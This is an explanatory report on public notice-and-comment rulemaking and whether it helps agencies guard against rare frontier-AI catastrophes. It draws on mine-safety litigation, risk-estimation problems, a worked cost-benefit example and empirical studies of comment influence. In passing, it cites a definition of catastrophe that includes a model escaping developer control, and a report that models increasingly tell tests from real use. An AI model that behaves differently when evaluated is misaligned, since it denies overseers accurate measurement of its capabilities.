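# Public participation in rulemaking on frontier AI risks: does it help prevent rare catastrophes?

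## How does the public take part in making regulations?

Public participation in rulemaking is how people outside a government agency can influence the binding rules it writes. Legislatures often pass statutes in broad terms and leave agencies to decide details such as how much space a mine shelter needs per person or how much of a toxin a factory may emit. In the United States, outsiders influence these details mainly through notice-and-comment, a procedure that Congress created in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them, and then issues the final rule.

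Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable AI systems, partly to prevent accidents and attacks that may never happen but would be very large if they did. People disagree about whether public comment improves such rules, and the answer depends partly on what the comment procedure requires an agency to do.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

"Frontier AI" loosely means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Legislators need a more precise definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the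 law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In policy discussions, catastrophic risk usually means a small chance of very large harm. The RAISE Act defines that harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The Act doesn't specify a probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

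### One rule from start to finish

A US rule on emergency shelters in coal mines shows every stage of the federal procedure, including a lawsuit. Like the AI rules this report considers, it was meant to limit deaths in rare disasters. The account below follows *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2010), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

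In 2006, after several mine accidents with multiple deaths, Congress told the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, to study shelters where trapped miners could wait for rescue. NIOSH reported in December 2007. That same month, Congress ordered the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to propose a rule consistent with NIOSH's recommendations by mid-June 2008 and to finish it by the end of the year.

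Agencies usually spend a long time drafting a rule before they propose it. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) reports that a working group at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically spends two to three years on a major rule. The group gathers evidence and consults interest groups, and then the agency's lawyers and the White House budget office review the text. The rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not require agencies to hold these early conversations in public. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) cites a count of 450 meetings between officials and interested parties before regulators proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks. Financial institutions or their representatives attended 93.1% of them. The paper also cites a study of EPA air-pollution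 rules, which found that the stage before the proposal lasts about twice as long as the stage after it.

MSHA published its proposal on June 16, 2008. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice must name the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or a description of the issues. Pierce explains that courts also require the agency to disclose the data it means to rely on, so that people can criticise them. The agency also opens a docket, the public file that holds its analyses and, later, the comments. MSHA proposed 60 cubic feet of shelter per miner instead of the 85 NIOSH had recommended, and hands-on training once a year instead of every quarter, as NIOSH's research supported.

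Then the comment period began. The APA sets no minimum length for comment periods. Executive orders by Presidents Clinton and Obama called for at least 60 days, but *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla, 2011) found a median of 32 days across 703 comment periods that agencies announced on selected dates in 2010. The sample includes other notices as well as proposed rules. The comments that the court cites in the mine case arrived between mid-July and mid-August.

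Several comments were highly specific. The miners' union pointed to studies, some of which MSHA had cited, in which miners forgot emergency skills within about 90 days of training. A shelter manufacturer calculated that a unit 5.5 feet high and 8 feet wide would have to be 27 feet long, too long to tow around a corner in a mine. NIOSH also commented, and weakened its earlier position on space. It had based its recommendation on civil-defence research on families in nuclear fallout shelters, which was hard to apply to mines, and it now supported 60 cubic feet.

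After the deadline, an agency has to work through the comments. Gehrke and Paz write that at the EPA, staff or contractors group the form letters together, split long comments into sections, and send each section to the person responsible for that part of the rule. The agency's lawyers look for comments that seem to lay the groundwork for a lawsuit. Staff then draft responses by theme, and the agency publishes them in the preamble to the final rule (the explanatory text in front of it), in a separate document in the docket, or both. The APA itself requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The agency must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

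MSHA issued its final rule on December 31, 2008, leaving the training provision essentially as proposed. It kept the space requirement of 60 cubic feet but added a sliding scale for mines with low ceilings, down to 30 cubic feet in the lowest. The union sued over both provisions, and in October 2010 it won on training and lost on space.

### Why an agency must answer, and how far it may move

The APA requires an agency to consider comments but does not explicitly require it to reply. Courts added that duty, and the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". The duty follows from how judges review a rule. They ask whether the agency has shown a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. They accept only the reasons the agency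 gave at the time. If the agency could leave contrary evidence unanswered, a judge would have no way to tell a considered choice from an arbitrary one.

In the training dispute, NIOSH had described an experiment in which only 10% of sampled miners were still proficient a year after mastering a task, compared with 70% of those who practised every quarter. Putting on an emergency breathing device takes six steps, and operating a shelter takes eighteen. MSHA acknowledged in its preamble that some commenters wanted hands-on practice every 90 days, but replied in effect that its own "knowledge and expertise" supported annual training, without saying what that knowledge was. The D.C. Circuit held that the training provision was arbitrary and refused to let the government's lawyer supply better reasons at the hearing.

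The union won only a limited victory, though. The judges left the rule in force and did not order quarterly training. They sent the training provision back to MSHA to explain or, if the record did not support it, to reopen for comment. A good comment can force an agency to explain its decision, but the agency can still reject the commenter's request if its reasons are adequate.

There is no authoritative definition of a "significant" comment. Gehrke and Paz report that the EPA has largely treated comments as significant if they are on topic and bring new data or a specific, reasoned argument. It can dismiss an unsupported opinion by simply stating that it disagrees. Access to the courts is also uneven. According to Pierce, judges always let a regulated firm challenge a rule that costs it money, but often hold that a person who would have benefited from a rule has no right to challenge an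 agency's refusal to issue it.

A second doctrine limits how far a final rule may depart from the proposal. Agencies often change their proposals because of the comments, as the D.C. Circuit (2008) remarked in another mining case. But the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, which means that interested people should have been able to anticipate the change and comment on it.

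MSHA failed that test in a rule about ventilation. It had proposed a minimum air speed of 300 feet per minute at one point in the system, but no maximum in the conveyor-belt tunnels, because research suggested that limiting the flow could make fires more dangerous. The final rule then capped the speed there at 500 feet per minute. The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap in *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2005). Some speakers at the public hearings had asked for a maximum, but the warning has to come from the agency. The shelter rule survived the same objection, even though MSHA had cut the space by half for some miners, because MSHA had named low ceilings as a problem in the proposal and specifically asked for comments on it.

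Pierce sees a perverse effect in the doctrine, which protects people's right to comment on a proposed text. Any large change after the proposal puts the rule at risk in court, so an agency has a strong incentive to settle the main issues beforehand, when private meetings matter most. It can keep some freedom by putting its open questions into the proposal, as MSHA did with the low mines, but only on questions it has already thought of.

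### Which documents bind anyone

Agencies ask for public views in several kinds of document, and news reports tend to run them together. The legal differences are large.

| Document | Does the agency have to take comments first? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | No; the document is itself a call for views | No |
| Proposed rule | No; its publication opens the comment period | No |
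| Final rule | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| Interim final rule | No, if an exception applies; comments come during or after its start | Yes |
| Guidance | No | No |

A request for information can come years before a rule and may not lead to one. People who respond may influence officials, but if the agency ignores them, they have no rule to challenge. By contrast, firms must comply with an interim final rule from the day it takes effect, and the agency may revise it later in response to comments.

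Agencies issue guidance to explain to firms how they read the law or intend to apply it. As a comment on the *Perez* case in the *Harvard Law Review* explains, the APA requires notice and comment for regulations with the force of law, but not for an agency's interpretations, which lack that force. The D.C. Circuit had for years required a comment period whenever an agency changed an interpretation of its own regulations, because it was concerned that agencies would otherwise rewrite their rules by reinterpreting them. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2015. Firms may well follow guidance even though it isn't legally binding, because it indicates what enforcement to expect.

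### When an agency may skip comment

The APA does not require agencies to consult the public on guidance, which falls under its exception for interpretative rules and general statements of policy. Rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure are exempt on the same terms. The APA's rulemaking section also entirely excludes military and foreign affairs, agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Some measures on frontier AI would fall under these exclusions. For instance, if the government set safety conditions for AI models in its purchasing contracts, this section would not require it to consult the public first, although another statute might.

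The most flexible exception is "good cause". An agency may go straight to a final rule if it finds that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must publish that finding with brief reasons. Emergencies are the obvious case, but agencies often use the exception in less urgent situations too. An agency with good cause can also skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect.

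### What participation is for

In the 2005 ventilation case, the D.C. Circuit said the notice requirement has three purposes: to test a rule against diverse public comment, to be fair to the people the rule affects, and to let them put evidence on record for a court to use later. The first purpose concerns information, and the manufacturer's calculation about the 27-foot shelter is a small example. The miners' union could win because of the third, since its objection and the studies behind it were already in the record when the judges reviewed the case.

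The second purpose, narrowly stated, is fairness. Advocates of participation usually make the broader claim that it gives rules legitimacy, meaning that people have better grounds to accept a rule, even one they dislike, if they had a real chance to argue against it. A single comment rarely serves all these purposes equally. For example, one company's technical memorandum may contain the best data in the docket but do nothing for legitimacy, while ten thousand letters from worried residents may show officials how strongly people feel without giving a court any basis for testing the rule.

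Methods of participation also differ in how much power they give the public. Practitioners often arrange them on a scale with five steps: informing the public, consulting it, involving it throughout the work, collaborating with it on the choice, and letting it decide. Notice-and-comment is a form of consultation. The agency must consider comments and answer significant ones, but it does not treat them as votes, and it makes the final decision. The APA also lets anyone petition an agency to make, amend or repeal a rule. An advisory committee goes somewhat further. One met in public and advised MSHA on ventilation a decade before the 2003 proposal, though MSHA still left out the air-speed limits that the committee had discussed. A referendum is at the far end of the scale, where the public decides. Citizens' panels, in which a small group of lay people hears experts and then makes a recommendation,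 can fall almost anywhere in between, depending on what the authority has promised to do with the recommendation.

The European Union has no general equivalent of the APA. The European Commission consults the public under its own guidelines, usually before it proposes a law and again on many drafts of the detailed rules that follow. Someone whose comment the Commission ignores generally cannot get the rule struck down for that reason, so European consultation does more to inform the Commission and give its rules legitimacy than to support review by the courts.

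## Why are rare catastrophes a hard case for public comment?

People who commented on the coal-mine shelters could cite miners' deaths in recent accidents and research on how fast emergency skills fade, and a union represented the people who would have to use the shelters. People commenting on a rule against AI catastrophes have little accident data to cite, and if the rule works, nobody sees anything happen. The future victims could be anyone, so they have no union of their own to represent them.

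### Little accident data

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how an analyst would ideally estimate the risk of a disaster. She would break the disaster into steps, test each step under nearly real conditions or look up how often it had happened, and combine the results. In practice, analysts lack the historical data and can't run realistic tests.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that existing records often show that an incident occurred but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used. To know how much danger AI adds, analysts also need to know how often cyber, chemical or biological attacks succeed without it, and attacks without AI will be harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary operations. Analysts can ask experts for estimates instead, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*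 (2026), researchers have done little to study the limits of this method for frontier AI.

Combining the probabilities of the steps is also hard, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker picked at random has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 10,000. But an attacker skilled enough for the first step may well manage the others. If such an attacker has an even chance at each later step, the attack succeeds 1 time in 80. Two careful analysts could agree on the 1 in 10 figure and still produce estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100.

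A run of years without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if a complication has not happened in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. By the same rule, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 1 in 10,000. This assumes the years are alike, which they aren't if each year's AI models are more capable than the last.

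With so little data, people's estimates of a risk depend mostly on their starting assumptions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that doctors have used on 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. A doctor who starts out believing that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one gets a limit of 0.11% from the same 167 patients. People commenting on an AI rule can likewise reach very different estimates from the same record of no catastrophes, without anyone having made a mistake.

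Outsiders may be more useful for thinking of disasters than for estimating their probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks from frontier AI, so they mainly lack a full list of possible catastrophes to assign probabilities to. It proposes that some people write detailed scenarios while others independently estimate the likelihood and damage, as an insurer would. A grid operator could add to that list by describing a failure that nobody at the agency had considered, but the agency would still have to judge how likely the failure is.

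### Future victims have no organisation

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, covers harms from both technologies. Automated decision systems have already hurt identifiable people. A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania disproportionately targeted low-income families, and a hospital algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. These people can complain, sue, or ask a civil rights group to comment for them. The committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now, though possibly catastrophic. The people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic don't know in advance that they would be victims, so they have no more reason to organize than anyone else.

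Developers also have a much stronger incentive to comment than the public does. Suppose that a safeguard costs developers $2 billion a year and spares Americans about $2.5 billion a year in expected damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. Each would pay $200 million to $400 million a year, which easily justifies hiring lawyers and engineers to write comments. The benefit, spread over some 340 million people, comes to about $7 each per year, so few of them would read a proposed rule to secure it.

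This is a standard collective action problem, and it does not always prevent action. Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, notes that the Clean Air Act and the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer both passed, although the economist Mancur Olson's theory predicted that such widely shared benefits would go unprovided. Charities and academics can also speak for people who don't organise themselves. But a group that speaks for future victims cannot ask them whether it has understood their situation, whereas the miners' union could ask miners. As Pierce found, courts also often refuse to hear people who would have benefited from a rule, so a regulator has less reason to fear a lawsuit from them.

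### Success is invisible

When a safeguard prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had been no danger. The year-2000 computer bug caused little damage, which people could take as proof either that the repairs had worked or that the warnings had been exaggerated.

Politicians who spend money on prevention may get no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the idea that the public is indifferent. Both findings could be right, since voters may want preparedness when asked about it but not notice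 whether they got it. If so, a comment period could help a little by asking people before a disaster, although it reaches only those who hear about it.

The invisibility of prevented catastrophes also discourages people who know of a danger from speaking up. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, reported in *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expect that if nothing happens, others will call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. The pattern held among AI researchers and local policymakers, and it was stronger when the person giving the warning would bear responsibility for the judgement. An engineer who signs a warning in a public docket takes this risk. If the agency listens to her and the safeguard works, she may seem to have been wrong because nothing happened.

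### Does the public neglect such risks or exaggerate them?

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks neglect is the main danger. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) adapts the idea of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. As people overfish, catches shrink and prices rise, and societies can learn from these warnings to cooperate. But a rare catastrophe may come without warning, and there may be no second chance.

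Wiener gives three main causes for the neglect of rare catastrophes. The first is the "unavailability heuristic": people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so an unprecedented event seems unlikely. The second is "mass numbing", in which concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths may feel little worse than a thousand. The third is "underdeterrence". Fear of lawsuits and penalties normally restrains firms, but no firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to hold it liable.

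Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about unprecedented catastrophes. Critics of public input usually make the opposite complaint, that lay people overreact to frightening dangers while experts stay calm. Wiener accepts that people often worry more than experts about vivid risks they have experienced.

It is less clear whether Wiener's argument applies to AI. His own earlier review acknowledges findings by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, but most people have seen one in a film. Wiener suspects that Hollywood makes disasters look silly, though films could just as well make them easy to imagine. The public's response to a catastrophe therefore can't be predicted just from the fact that it has never happened.

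Neglect can also turn into alarm quickly. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that agencies increasingly write rules after notorious events, which are often unrepresentative of the wider problem. If the first AI disaster were a cyberattack, most comments would probably be about cyberattacks, even if engineered pathogens were the greater danger. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to the size of a risk, since it may only reflect whether a disaster has happened recently.

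Wiener argues that society's inability to learn from experience is the best reason to act early on such risks, and a stronger one than uncertainty alone. He doesn't conclude that governments should adopt every precaution. He points out that people can imagine more disasters if they consider lower probabilities, and that no government can guard against all of them. Precautions can also backfire. For example, trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

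### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows what kind of comment would help an agency decide. A safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion in damage. The agency thinks that chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

| Per year | If the chance is 1 in 100 | If the chance is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without the safeguard | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
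| Expected damage the safeguard prevents | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net value | +$3 billion | −$1.95 billion |

The average of the two net values is $0.525 billion a year. If the agency has to decide now, it should adopt the safeguard.

The agency could instead wait to see whether an accident happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes a general "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. In this case, the agency would learn almost nothing by waiting. Ten years will pass without an accident about 90% of the time if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9% of the time if it is 1 in 10,000. Ten quiet years would therefore lower the probability that the higher chance is the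 true one only from 50% to 47.5%, and the safeguard would still be worth about $0.4 billion a year. It would take more than 40 quiet years to change the agency's mind, and there would be no safeguard during that time.

Suppose someone can run a test, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The test has two possible results. One is ten times as likely if the higher chance is correct, and the other is ten times as likely if the lower chance is correct, which gives the test an evidential weight of 10 to 1. If the result favors the lower chance, the probability of the higher one falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11. The safeguard would then lose $1.5 billion a year on average, so the agency rejects it. If the result favors the higher chance, the agency adopts the safeguard and expects to gain about $2.55 billion a year.

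Before the test, the two results are equally likely, so an agency that tests first can expect half of $2.55 billion, or about $1.275 billion a year. Adopting the safeguard without testing would yield $0.525 billion a year, so the test is worth $0.75 billion a year. Even perfect knowledge of the chance would be worth only $0.975 billion.

The test is valuable because it can reverse the decision. Evidence that favours the lower chance by less than about 1.5 to 1 can't do that on its own. Real tests may be weaker than 10 to 1, especially when their results are reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. The public usually can't run the best tests, because developers control the models.

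Comments improve the decision only if they bear on the chance of an accident or the effect of the safeguard, however many arrive. Ten thousand copies of one good argument help no more than a single copy. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. For example, two that each favour the lower chance by 1.3 to 1 would together be enough to reverse the decision.

A comment can also be valuable without new evidence about the chance of an accident. The safeguard pays for itself only if it cuts that chance by at least 40%. If a security engineer shows that attackers could usually get around it, and that it would cut the chance by only 20%, the agency would expect to lose about $1 billion a year by adopting it.

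### What the example leaves out

The calculation takes the $1 trillion as given, but any such figure depends on a judgement about what lives are worth. According to Wiener's review, Posner used $50,000 per life in his book, when the US government was using about $7 million in its health regulations. Posner chose the low number to show that his case for precaution would survive it. In the example, though, the choice would determine whether the safeguard is worth the money. If the damage consisted entirely of deaths, $1 trillion at $7 million each would be about 143,000 people. At $50,000 each, the same deaths would count as about $7 billion, and the safeguard would be a waste of money even at the higher chance. Testing an AI model can't settle which value is right, but people can at least use comments to tell the agency what they think about it and why.

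The total in the example also doesn't depend on who bears the costs or receives the benefits. It is the same whether developers pay the $2 billion or pass it on to their customers, and whether the accident would hit people who profit from AI or people who never use it, though these differences might matter a great deal to those affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while over half do in some countries. An engineered pandemic would reach both people who use AI and people who don't. Some people may also think it unfair for a company to expose them to a small chance of death without asking them, even if the expected benefits are larger.

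Ordinary people's most useful comments may be on these questions, which require no technical knowledge. A letter may make a good argument about whether anyone should impose a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe on others, even if it offers no useful evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. But the people who write in are not a representative sample, so their reasons are a safer guide for an agency than the number of people on each side.

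Finally, the example is simpler than the decisions a real agency would face, because it has one accident, two possible probabilities and a safeguard with no side effects. A real safeguard might, for instance, restrict access to models that defenders use to find security flaws, which would reduce one risk while increasing another.

### How to judge participation without counting disasters

Suppose public participation halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Researchers would need roughly 4,700 years of records with participation, and as many without it, to detect that difference reliably by counting catastrophes. So they have to rely on things they can observe sooner, five of which are especially useful.

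The most direct measure of whether public comment helps is the number of errors it catches. A comment catches an error when it identifies a mistake in the draft, such as a wrong assumption about how a safeguard works, and the agency corrects it. Researchers can often check this by comparing the draft, the comments and the final rule. They also need to consider how serious each error was, because closing one loophole may matter more than correcting fifty definitions.

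A broader way to judge a consultation is by the evidence it adds, including test results, incident reports and new scenarios that the agency did not already have. This measure deserves particular weight for frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. By that standard, a consultation can succeed without changing the rule if officials understand the danger better afterwards.

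Researchers can also record whether safeguards became stronger or weaker between the draft and the final rule, and whose comments the changes followed. A stronger safeguard isn't always better, since the one in the example wastes $1.95 billion a year if the true chance is 1 in 10,000. A weaker rule may be an improvement if the draft was unworkable, as the shelter rule's original space requirement might have been in low mines. So the reasons for a change matter as much as its direction. It is more reassuring if an agency weakens a safeguard after firms send data that others can check than after firms merely object to the cost.

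Once a rule is issued, its effect depends on whether firms comply. A safeguard that would halve the risk if every firm followed it could easily fall below the 40% break-even point if some ignore it. Participation might improve compliance by making a rule clearer or by persuading firms that it is fair. Inspections and audits can measure compliance, but a high rate means little if firms got the rule weakened until it required only what they were already doing.

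Trust is the measure closest to legitimacy. Surveys can show whether people, including those who lost the argument, think the agency listened and accept the result. Trust is also the easiest of the five measures to raise without making anyone safer, since an agency could run a friendly consultation, win people's confidence and still adopt a safeguard that doesn't work.

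## Do public comments change rules?

Agencies often change a proposed rule after public comment, but they usually adjust details and keep the main policy. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s, mostly by comparing proposed rules with final ones and checking whether the changes match what commenters asked for. The rules they studied cover pollution, workplace hazards, banking, broadcasting and other subjects, but not frontier AI.

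### Early studies disagreed about business

In 1992 the lawyer E. Donald Elliott compared notice-and-comment to Kabuki theatre, meaning that agencies make their real decisions elsewhere and then act out a consultation. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) review several attempts to test this claim and add their own.

One of the first studies, Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), used eleven rules from different agencies as case studies. Most of the final rules differed from the proposals, but only one of the changes altered the core of the policy. Golden also found that business had only weak influence over the results. Ordinary citizens had even less chance to influence them, since none commented on five of the eight rules from the EPA and the highway safety agency.

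Another researcher, William West, interviewed officials who had worked on 42 randomly chosen regulations. Their accounts help explain why large changes are rare. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has spent years on the analysis and on getting its own offices to agree. A fundamental change would waste some of that work and might require a second comment period.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) found more business influence than Golden did. They examined forty rules from four agencies, choosing rules that had attracted little public attention. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, and the agencies tended to move the final rules in the direction businesses wanted.

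Both studies may be right about their own samples. Companies are often the only commenters on an obscure rule, so the agency hears their objections and no reply, while somebody usually answers them on a contested rule. A later study of more contentious rules, described below, found no clear advantage for coalitions made up mainly of businesses.

Cuéllar's *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005) examined what made comments succeed in three rulemakings, one of them on nuclear regulation. Agencies changed the rules in response to comments, and they were more likely to accept suggestions from comments written with more sophistication. Part of the business advantage may therefore come from better drafting, since companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do it. But three rules are too few to settle the matter, and it's hard to separate the effect of good writing from that of a better argument.

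### Much of the influence comes before the proposal

Comparing proposed and final rules misses anything that happened before the proposal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, tried to fill this gap by following a complete set of EPA standards on toxic air pollution from early development until after the agency issued them. In a later article, Wagner and colleagues report that the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule before it published a proposal, while public interest groups were largely absent.

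The comment period was only slightly less lopsided. Industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, compared with 2.4 from public interest groups. More than half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups.

These figures measure contact, not influence. An official who writes a limit on factory emissions needs to know what equipment the factories use, and may call the companies a dozen times without conceding anything. But if a company persuades the agency to drop a requirement at this stage, the requirement never appears in the proposal, and a researcher who starts from the proposal won't see the change.

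The count of contacts depends on what officials record. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering emergency limits on formaldehyde in the 1980s, a senior official met a lawyer for the industry's trade association every month. Unions asked for meetings several times and got no reply. The docket index doesn't list the industry meetings, and Wagner and colleagues know of them only from press reports and other outside accounts. OSHA's formaldehyde rule still became more protective between the proposal and the final version, so the meetings did not give the industry control of the outcome.

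### The same procedure works differently in three agencies

Wagner and colleagues studied 125 rules that three agencies had issued between the early 1980s and 2009. They included every rule from one programme at each agency, which kept them from favouring famous cases. They used the docket indexes to record who had contacted the agency and when. Law students then read the preambles to the final rules and recorded whether the agency had accepted each significant comment and, if so, whether the change made the rule stricter or weaker.

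| | EPA: tests of chemicals | OSHA: workplace safety and health | FCC: broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Share of comments from business | 89% | About two-thirds | About two-thirds, leaving out two rules with thousands of comments |
| Who opposed business? | Usually nobody | Unions, on most rules | Often other businesses |
| Response to comments | Rejected 56%, accepted 24%, unclear for the rest | Rejected most on health rules, accepted most on safety rules | Rejected a majority |
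| Direction of changes | 91% weaker, where the direction was clear | 51% stricter, 42% weaker | About twice as many towards less regulation as towards more |

The EPA rules required manufacturers to test their chemicals for toxicity, so they resemble proposals to make AI developers test their models. For the average rule, the agency recorded 28 contacts with outsiders before the proposal, 8 comments during the comment period, and 15 contacts afterwards. Public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. In some cases the agency and the industry had effectively negotiated the proposal before anyone else saw it.

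The EPA rejected most of the industry's comments even though nobody was arguing the other side. Wagner and colleagues offer two explanations. The agency's scientists may have judged the comments on their merits and found most of them weak. In one case, the agency made a test rule stricter than the version it had worked out with the industry, and kept it when the companies objected. Alternatively, the industry may have won what it most wanted before the proposal, so that losing the remaining arguments mattered less. Companies challenged the substance of only three of the 38 rules in court, which fits either explanation.

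The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the main environmental group involved, accepted the general approach of negotiating, and a federal court called it preferable to "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering", provided that the agency then put the result out for comment. But a comment period gives little protection against a bad bargain if no one outside the industry comments. The bargaining also continued later, and the EPA eventually revised all 38 rules, generally under pressure from the companies they covered.

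OSHA's process is more like a trial. After receiving written comments, OSHA holds a public hearing where witnesses testify and other parties can cross-examine them, and then it accepts written replies. At least one labour group commented on 87% of the rules. Participants openly disagreed on more than half of the issues, whereas the EPA study found no issue on which commenters disagreed. On balance, the changes made OSHA's rules slightly stricter, even though most comments came from industry.

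In one of the clearest examples, commenters caught an error in an OSHA rule on concrete construction. OSHA had proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Experts testified that neither was likely to take the structural loads into account, so OSHA changed the rule to require approval from someone qualified in structural design.

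Commenters had less success when they disputed the science. In its rules on asbestos and formaldehyde, OSHA mostly kept to the views of its own staff and consultants on animal studies, cancer data and risk models, whether the criticism came from companies or unions. It was more open to comments on its safety rules, where workers and employers knew the equipment and how people used it. If regulators of frontier AI behave similarly, outsiders may find it easier to change how a safeguard works than to change the official estimate of the danger.

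At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, the number of business comments is a poor guide to who won, because broadcasters, satellite companies and film studios often opposed one another. The commission tends to publish broad questions first and settle the issues one by one, which gives people more chances to respond before it commits itself. In the case studies, advocates of small local radio stations and of better children's television won several important points against established broadcasters.

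The students coded what each agency said it had done in response to the comments it considered significant, a limitation shared by most of this literature. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to present itself as responsive, and it may leave out comments it would rather not discuss.

### Rules with higher stakes

Agencies might listen more carefully when a rule is expensive and politicians are watching. Shapiro tested this in *When Will They Listen?* with twelve rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them.

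That figure includes many small changes. Agencies agreed to 54% of requests for clearer wording but only 38% of requests to change the substance. They disagreed with 65% of requests for stricter regulation and 59% of requests for weaker regulation, so neither side had a large advantage. They agreed with only 29% of economic arguments and 14% of legal ones, although legal arguments received the longest replies.

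The length of an agency's reply to a comment is a poor sign of the comment's influence. An agency that isn't considering a change may still write pages about a legal objection because it wants to defend the rule in court. A reply can be useful even when the rule stays the same, since the agency can use it to explain how it interprets an unclear provision.

In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) studied how commenters try to persuade agencies. They read 300 comments from organisations on 30 financial rules that six agencies wrote after the 2008 crisis. They found that 80% of the comments contained only information, such as data, predictions about a rule's effects, or a statement of what the organisation wanted. Threats were rare, and richer organisations were no more likely to make them. These findings count against some scholars' view of commenting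 as a form of bargaining, in which a company threatens to sue or to complain to Congress unless the agency gives way.

This is encouraging if comments are supposed to inform regulators, but the threat of a lawsuit may still matter. An agency knows that a large bank can afford to sue, even if the bank's letter never mentions going to court. Organisations that did sue had almost always commented first, and those comments had contained a legal threat. Libgober and Rashin also warn that the pattern may differ outside finance, for example in environmental regulation.

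### Thousands of letters add little

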